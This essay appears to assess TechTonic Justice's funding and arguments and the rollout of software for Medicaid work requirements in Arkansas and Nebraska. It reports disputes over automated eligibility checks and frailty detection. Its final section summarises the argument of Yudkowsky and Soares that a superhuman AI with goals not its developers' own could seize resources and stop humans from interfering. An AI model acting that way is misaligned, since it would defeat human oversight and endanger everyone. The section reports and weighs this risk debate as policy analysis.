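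The two grants total $400,000, less than a fifth of the annual budget of "above $2 million" that TechTonic Justice reported in spring 2026. They also date from an earlier period, as the Ford grant ended in June 2025, so they are little help in identifying who funds the organisation now. The new chief of staff was to help De Liban continue raising money from institutions and "branch out" to individual donors, which suggests that foundations and similar bodies still provide most of the funding.

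The budget figure is plausible. The posts advertised in 2026 paid between $95,000 and $130,000, so ten people on such salaries would cost roughly $1 million to $1.3 million before benefits, travel and other expenses. However, the figure describes planned spending and comes from the organisation's own job advertisement. Better evidence would come from Form 990, the annual return in which US charities report their revenue, spending and board members' names. But a charity whose financial year ends in December can get an extension and file its 2025 return as late as November 2026.

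A Form 990 would also help clarify how the organisation is governed. TechTonic Justice has a board of directors with committees, and the chief of staff's duties include helping to expand the board. The advertisement does not name the board members or explain how they oversee De Liban, who is both founder and president. Board oversight matters more than usual here because the organisation has grown so quickly around one person.

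Humanity AI, a fund in which the Ford Foundation and nine other foundations pool money for work on AI and the public interest, did not include TechTonic Justice among its first grantees in May 2026. Ford's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants of $500,000 each to organisations such as the AI Now Institute and TechEquity, and $3 million for a project led by Data & Society on how communities can influence AI. The fund planned to open a further $10 million to applicants that summer and expressed particular interest in the communities closest to AI's effects. TechTonic Justice would fit that description well and could still receive support later.

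### Results since the launch

TechTonic Justice's home page calls its approach a "battle-tested model", but the testing took place before the organisation existed, when one lawyer used the method successfully in Arkansas. Its 2026 advertisements for organising directors described the state work more cautiously as "learning by doing" and asked for people who could learn from "strategic losses". The advertisements are more accurate, because the new organisation is still trying to spread the method to other states.

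The organisation has demonstrably produced a report, two guides and press attention so far. Its home page features 2025 coverage from the New York Times, the WBUR radio programme On Point and The Lever, a news site. Public education and press work are part of its model, so this coverage counts as activity, but it is not evidence that anyone regained a benefit or that an agency changed a system.

Neither the home page nor the 2026 advertisements mention any cases won, systems withdrawn or number of lawyers trained since November 2024. The omission is significant because the organisation was recruiting staff and seeking donors, which gave it good reason to mention such results. It may be too early for them, though. The campaign against RUGs took more than two and a half years, and by spring 2026 TechTonic Justice had had most of its staff for only about a year.

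Because the organisation works indirectly, its results will be hard to measure even later. If a legal aid office wins a case after its lawyers attended a training session, the court record may name only the office. The most convincing evidence would be legal aid offices describing a system they had not recognised before the training and what they were then able to do about it.

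## What it argues about AI in public benefits and about AI risk

TechTonic Justice's objections to AI in public benefits are part of a wider political argument. In *Austerity Intelligence*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, De Liban (2025) argues that officials, employers and landlords use AI in ways that weaken democracy. Voting, going to meetings and suing the government take time, energy and money. Someone who wrongly loses Medicaid may spend those on phone calls, unpaid bills and food bank queues, and have less left for politics.

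De Liban writes that AI has nowhere improved access to jobs, housing or benefits on a scale that matches its harms, and takes this as a sign that AI's underlying purpose is to entrench inequality. This is the essay's broadest and weakest claim, and the narrower arguments about public benefits are better. AI's effects do not prove its purpose, and automatic Medicaid renewals, which count as AI under De Liban's broad definition, are an obvious possible counterexample to the claim about access.

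### Scale, human review and refusal

De Liban says part of AI's appeal to those in power is that it acts at "scales and speeds impossible with analog methods". Scale can also make mistakes easier to correct. A faulty program makes the same mistake in every similar case, so once someone finds the fault, the state can correct all those cases. A hundred caseworkers who each make different mistakes leave no such pattern. But secrecy makes faults harder to find, and De Liban points out that most private companies don't have to disclose their use of AI and that most governments disclose too little.

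De Liban wants campaigners to present AI as an "illegitimate" way to make key life decisions. This implies that human review cannot make it legitimate, although officials often defend the software by saying that a person checks its output. The earlier cases give De Liban's view some support. Arkansas's nurses could not raise the hours that RUGs gave people, and Michigan's investigators let through thousands of fraud findings that the agency later reversed. A reviewer needs the evidence, enough time and the authority to overrule the software.

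De Liban's own view that human decision-makers are "generally easier to challenge and hold accountable" supports that kind of review. If they are, a state could require a named, qualified person to make every denial, based on the original records, and explain it. MACPAC's recommendation on medical denials comes close to this. But a state that automates to save on staff has little reason to pay for careful reviewers.

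Some harm cannot be undone, which is a better reason to refuse a use of AI altogether, instead of repairing it, than the faults De Liban lists. If a disabled man goes a week without help to eat, the state cannot make up for it by restoring his hours later. This is a good argument against automatic cuts, even by accurate software, though not against automatic renewals. De Liban calls the technology "opaque, irrational, inaccurate, deceptive, and often based on junk science", but a developer could fix most of those faults, and a published rule that compares someone's income with a limit has few of them to begin with.

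### The case for automation

Supporters of automation say that it treats similar people alike, decides faster and spares people paperwork. Sparing them paperwork has become important because, from January 2027, a new federal requirement will make many adults show that they work or do a similar activity for 80 hours a month, or that they are exempt, to keep Medicaid. Dan Brillman, who runs Medicaid at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), said in a CMS announcement that if a state can tell from its data that someone is working or exempt, "that person should not have to track down paperwork to prove it".

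One exemption covers people who are "medically frail", meaning too ill or disabled for the requirement to apply. In March 2026, Gainwell (2026), a company that processes Medicaid claims, launched a tool to find them. Its clinicians wrote rules covering more than 2,000 codes in medical, behavioural health and pharmacy claims. To separate temporary from permanent frailty, the software analyses related conditions together and checks how recent, frequent and severe the treatment was. Gainwell combines these rules with AI, and an optional feature processes doctors' forms and patients' questionnaires. Gainwell says the result is accurate and consistent, and offers the rules free to every state.

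This is a much better use of software than RUGs. If it works, a woman with advanced heart disease keeps her insurance without filling in a form, and any state can inspect the rules. The rules also give the same answer each time about whether she is frail, a question on which two caseworkers could easily disagree.

But Gainwell has a commercial interest because it sells the full service and the extras, and its announcement gives no error rate. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tech, Financial Firms Sign On to Build Medicaid Work Requirement* (2026), Gainwell was also one of more than 15 companies that joined the government's effort to implement the requirement, and it had faced allegations that it routinely failed to catch fraud and misspending.

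Researchers with no product to sell also support automatic checks. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) found that only a small share of current recipients neither meet the work requirement nor qualify for an exemption. It advised states to prioritise automatic checks and outreach over costly employment programmes. *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, is also favourable, provided states limit AI to tasks it does well. It warns that predictive tools will probably force states to choose between the risk of wrongly removing people and the risk of federal penalties for keeping ineligible people. A state worried about penalties could set the same software to exempt far fewer people.

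### What happened in Arkansas in 2018

Arkansas was the first state to enforce a Medicaid work requirement. From June 2018, some 60,000 people had to prove that they worked, volunteered or qualified for an exemption, according to Tradeoffs' *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Back* (2025). Within five months, 18,164 of them, about three in ten, had lost coverage for not complying. In March 2019 Judge James Boasberg blocked the requirement because federal officials had not adequately considered whether it would help the state provide medical care, according to The Nation's *A Federal Judge Strikes Down Arkansas’s Medicaid Work Requirement*.

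The requirement did not achieve its stated aim either. Karpman and Gangopadhyaya (2025), in *New Evidence Confirms Arkansas’s Medicaid Work Requirement Did Not Boost Employment*, summarised their journal article on the programme, which found that fewer adults had health insurance and employment did not rise. DeMillo (2026), in *Arkansas’ new work requirements come at a hard moment*, reported that other research on Arkansas reached the same two conclusions. The programme ran for less than a year, so slower effects on employment may not have had time to appear.

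De Liban and Trevor Hawkins, lawyers who sued to stop the programme, described it in *We Saw Medicaid Work Requirements Up Close. You Don't Want This Chaos*, published in the New York Times in June 2025 while Congress was debating a national version. Their client Adrian McGonigal had a chronic lung disease and worked 30 to 40 hours a week at a poultry plant, which should have been enough to meet the work requirement. They say the state's system for identifying workers automatically was faulty, and McGonigal could not manage the monthly online reports. He lost his insurance, could not afford his medicine, went to the emergency room several times and lost his job. Other clients received confusing ten-page letters and had to use a website that closed at 9 p.m.

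De Liban and Hawkins add that 92 percent of the people such rules target already work, study, care for family or have a disability. If that held in Arkansas, only about 4,800 of the 60,000 were doing none of these things, yet almost four times as many lost coverage. The comparison is rough because the 92 percent includes people who work fewer than 80 hours a month, but it strongly suggests that many of those removed should have kept their coverage.

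Their essay also says that "better technology won't be enough". Computer systems cannot get accurate data on everyone, and small differences between two records of someone's income can trigger a demand for more documents. If the letter is lost, the person loses their insurance. This is a sound argument against relying on data matching alone, but McGonigal's case also shows the value of accurate matching, which would have kept him insured without any online reports. The essay overstates its case in saying that attempts to use algorithms in Texas, Florida, Arkansas and Michigan "have all failed", because Texas's system, for all its errors, also renewed people correctly.

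Wilson and Thompson (2025), writing for the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health foundation, were more hopeful that other states could learn from Arkansas's problems, and it will soon be clear whether those states have.

### The national requirement

Congress passed the Medicaid work requirement in 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It applies to adults aged 19 to 64 covered through the Medicaid expansion, which most states used to cover more people on low incomes. They can comply by working, volunteering or training for 80 hours a month, by studying at least half-time, or by earning about $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Exempt groups include parents of children under 14, people in addiction treatment and the medically frail.

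Supporters defend the work requirement on grounds of cost and fairness. The Washington Examiner's *Deflating the controversy over Medicaid work requirements* puts the cost of the expansion group at nearly $180 billion a year. The federal government pays 90 percent of that, but only 50 to 77 percent of the cost of children, pregnant women and disabled people. The complaint about unequal funding is reasonable, but Congress could address it by changing the rates. A work requirement saves money mainly by reducing the number of people covered.

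Estimates of that reduction vary widely. According to The Washington Times (2026), CMS expects 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that, while the Urban Institute, a research organisation, projects 4.9 to 10.1 million in 2028.

The law defined medical frailty to include blindness, disability, substance use disorders and serious or complex illness. Detailed rules that CMS issued in June 2026 added that the condition must "significantly impair" the person's ability to meet the work requirement. States had been preparing lists of qualifying diseases and now had to rework their systems, KFF Health News reported in *Trump’s Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems*. A computer can use a chemotherapy claim to identify someone with cancer, but the claim is little evidence of whether that person can work 80 hours.

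A group of states sued on 29 June in *Massachusetts v. Oz*. A month later, in his *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Richard Stearns refused to pause the rule but left the states free to ask again. According to Healthcare Dive, he reasoned that the federal government would reimburse 90 percent of what the states spent developing their systems, and that Congress, not CMS, had set the tight deadline.

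On 29 October Stearns ruled partly for the states, striking down the extra test of frailty but upholding two limits on proof, according to ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026). States must reject a diagnosis that is more than a year old, and can accept a person's own statement only once in each continuous period of enrolment. Under the first limit, someone with a lifelong illness who has not seen a doctor recently could have their diagnosis rejected. The work requirement stands, and CMS could still appeal, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) noted in *Judge strikes down CMS ‘medical frailty’ policy for Medicaid work requirements*. If the ruling holds, fewer people will probably lose coverage over paperwork, according to KFF's *Court Decision Eases Burden of Proof to Qualify for Medical Frailty Exclusion* (2026).

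Two weeks later CMS gave states more time. The requirement still starts on 1 January 2027, but until the end of June a state may check compliance without removing anyone who fails. States must decide by 11 December whether to use the extra time, according to CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*. News From The States' *Arkansas still set to enforce Medicaid work requirements Jan. 1* (2026) reported that in mid-November Arkansas still planned to enforce the rule from the first day. Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, have promised to repeal the Medicaid changes in January, but President Trump could veto the repeal.

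### Where software enters and where it can fail

According to Southwest Arkansas Radio's *Arkansas Begins Medicaid Work Requirement Testing Ahead of 2027 Rollout*, the state's computers will first search wage records and data from other assistance programmes for evidence of work, and officials stress that this is not artificial intelligence. De Liban's definition would include it anyway. Whatever it is called, the system could miss a cleaner who is paid in cash and so appears in no wage record. Employers also report wages quarterly, while the requirement is monthly, a mismatch that was partly why Michigan's fraud system went wrong. Arkansas estimates that about 42,000 people could eventually lose coverage.

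The next step is to look for exemptions, but tools like Gainwell's can miss people who have just become ill. Manatt's *How Health Information Exchanges Can Identify Medically Frail Work Requirement Exemptions* reports that claims can take 90 days or more to appear. Someone who has just joined Medicaid, or could not afford a doctor before joining, may have no claims at all. Gainwell's *Solving the Medical Frailty Logic Puzzle for States* acknowledges that claims alone cannot identify everyone and recommends adding hospital records and disability data. A person's own statement could fill the remaining gap, but KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* found that in March 2026 Arkansas was among the few states that did not plan to accept it.

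If the software finds no evidence that a person is working, the state sends a notice, and the person has 30 days to respond with proof. This is the most dangerous point in the process, because the state cannot tell from a missing record whether the person is not working or has a job the database does not include. A state can reduce the harm by having a caseworker, before coverage ends, phone everyone the software could not match.

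Nebraska's work requirement, which started on 1 May 2026 and applies to about 70,000 people, is an early test. The state calls the launch very successful, reporting that 86 percent of affected applicants complied or were exempt and 93 percent of existing recipients kept their coverage. These results are far better than Arkansas's in 2018. Still, if 7 percent of all 70,000 lost coverage, that would be 4,900 people. CBS News reported that paperwork, not a failure to work, was causing the losses.

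Eli McCreary of Omaha, whose story appears in Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), has a long history of drug addiction and was diagnosed with kidney cancer in June. A hospital then told him that he was no longer insured, and he says a call centre told him he had not met the work requirement. He cancelled a scan and other tests. Under the wording of the law, he seems to qualify for an exemption on more than one ground, so a well-designed automatic check might have protected him. The account does not show that software caused the mistake, and local clinics and advocates blame many of Nebraska's problems on poor training and too few staff.

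### *Calculated Need* and the choice behind the software

The Nebraska case raises the question of whether the software or the policy is the real problem. Upturn, whose staff helped De Liban found the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, puts more weight on policy. *Calculated Need*, its 2025 report by Osman, Paul and Weil, analyses the algorithms that Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, DC, used to decide who could get home care through Medicaid at all. It also looks at how three of these governments developed their algorithms with vendors.

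As in Arkansas, states limit home care to people who need the level of care an institution provides, and each state decides how to measure that need. The report traces this requirement to a promise that home care would save money, which it could do only if states limited it to people who were in an institution or would otherwise enter one. Upturn's *Calculated Need* therefore calls both the requirement and the algorithms that enforce it "political". Emily Paul, who co-wrote it, told STAT (2025) that people talk about these tools as if they measured need, when they are "actually attempting to limit how many people are eligible for home care".

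If the legislature pays for too little care, a nurse with a fixed budget will have to turn people away, just as an algorithm would. Upturn's analysis explains this, and a campaign against algorithms can miss it. After Arkansas replaced RUGs with ARIA, many people failed to qualify. De Liban would probably agree with Upturn, since his essay treats AI as a tool of austerity. But TechTonic Justice wants certain uses of AI refused, while Upturn's argument leads towards a public debate about who should get care and how much to spend on it.

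A formula can also make that debate easier, because it puts the cut-off in writing, where a lawyer or journalist can find it. Nurses under quiet pressure to save money leave no document to challenge. The formula doesn't help if the state keeps it secret or, like Arkansas, cannot explain it. In the work requirement, the political choice is already public because Congress wrote the 80 hours into the law. Better software can reduce the number of people wrongly removed, but the question of whether someone who does not work should lose their insurance is still a political one.

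### Present harms and catastrophic risk

TechTonic Justice says that fears about AI are not only about "a grim, imagined future". It is responding to a public debate where the best-known worry is that AI will escape human control. The words "not only" allow for that worry, but "imagined" suggests that the worry deserves less weight than harm people already suffer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, make the opposite case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and so cannot choose exactly what goals a system ends up with. A system far more capable than people, with goals that leave no place for them, would take the resources people need to live and could stop them from interfering. Engineers usually make a technology safe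 by learning from its early failures, but here the first serious failure could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to halt the development of such systems.

Someone can give this risk priority without sharing their confidence. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, far more than any benefits system could cause. Extinction would also be irreversible, whereas Arkansas could restore home care after a bad decision. But nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened, the way Michigan's agency could count its false accusations, and even a tiny guess multiplied by eight billion will outweigh every present harm. That is a reason to examine the guess closely, but not to treat it as zero.

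Much of the disagreement is about politics rather than facts. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, two researchers in the ethics of technology, recommended in 2023 that people separate the assessment of particular risks from the politics of risk. The factual questions are how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could come and whether work done now would prevent it. TechTonic Justice's evidence has little bearing on these questions, since a faulty check of wage records reveals little about whether people could control a superhuman machine. A cut in home care is also just as real if extinction is possible, so someone could accept everything De Liban has documented and everything Yudkowsky and Soares argue.

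The rest is competition for attention and money. The evidence on public attention is reassuring. In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed more than 10,000 people news headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. The experiments did not test how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money. Legal aid lawyers and researchers who test advanced models will seldom apply for the same grants, so the competition for money is probably smaller than it looks.

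The problem is more serious in legislation. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers companies that develop the largest models. A legislature could pass a law like this and believe it had dealt with AI without addressing the software its state uses for Medicaid.

Some people answer that both concerns call for the same rules: disclosure, independent testing, reports of serious incidents, and liability for the people in charge. This argument has considerable merit, because a state that cannot explain a 16-page scoring formula is poorly equipped to supervise more capable systems. De Liban's essay and groups worried about catastrophic risk also both opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

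But shared rules would not give either side everything it needs. Medicaid recipients depend on clear notices, prompt hearings and benefits that continue during an appeal, but these protections would not restrain a dangerous AI system. Liability would not work either if an AI disaster left no one alive to sue.
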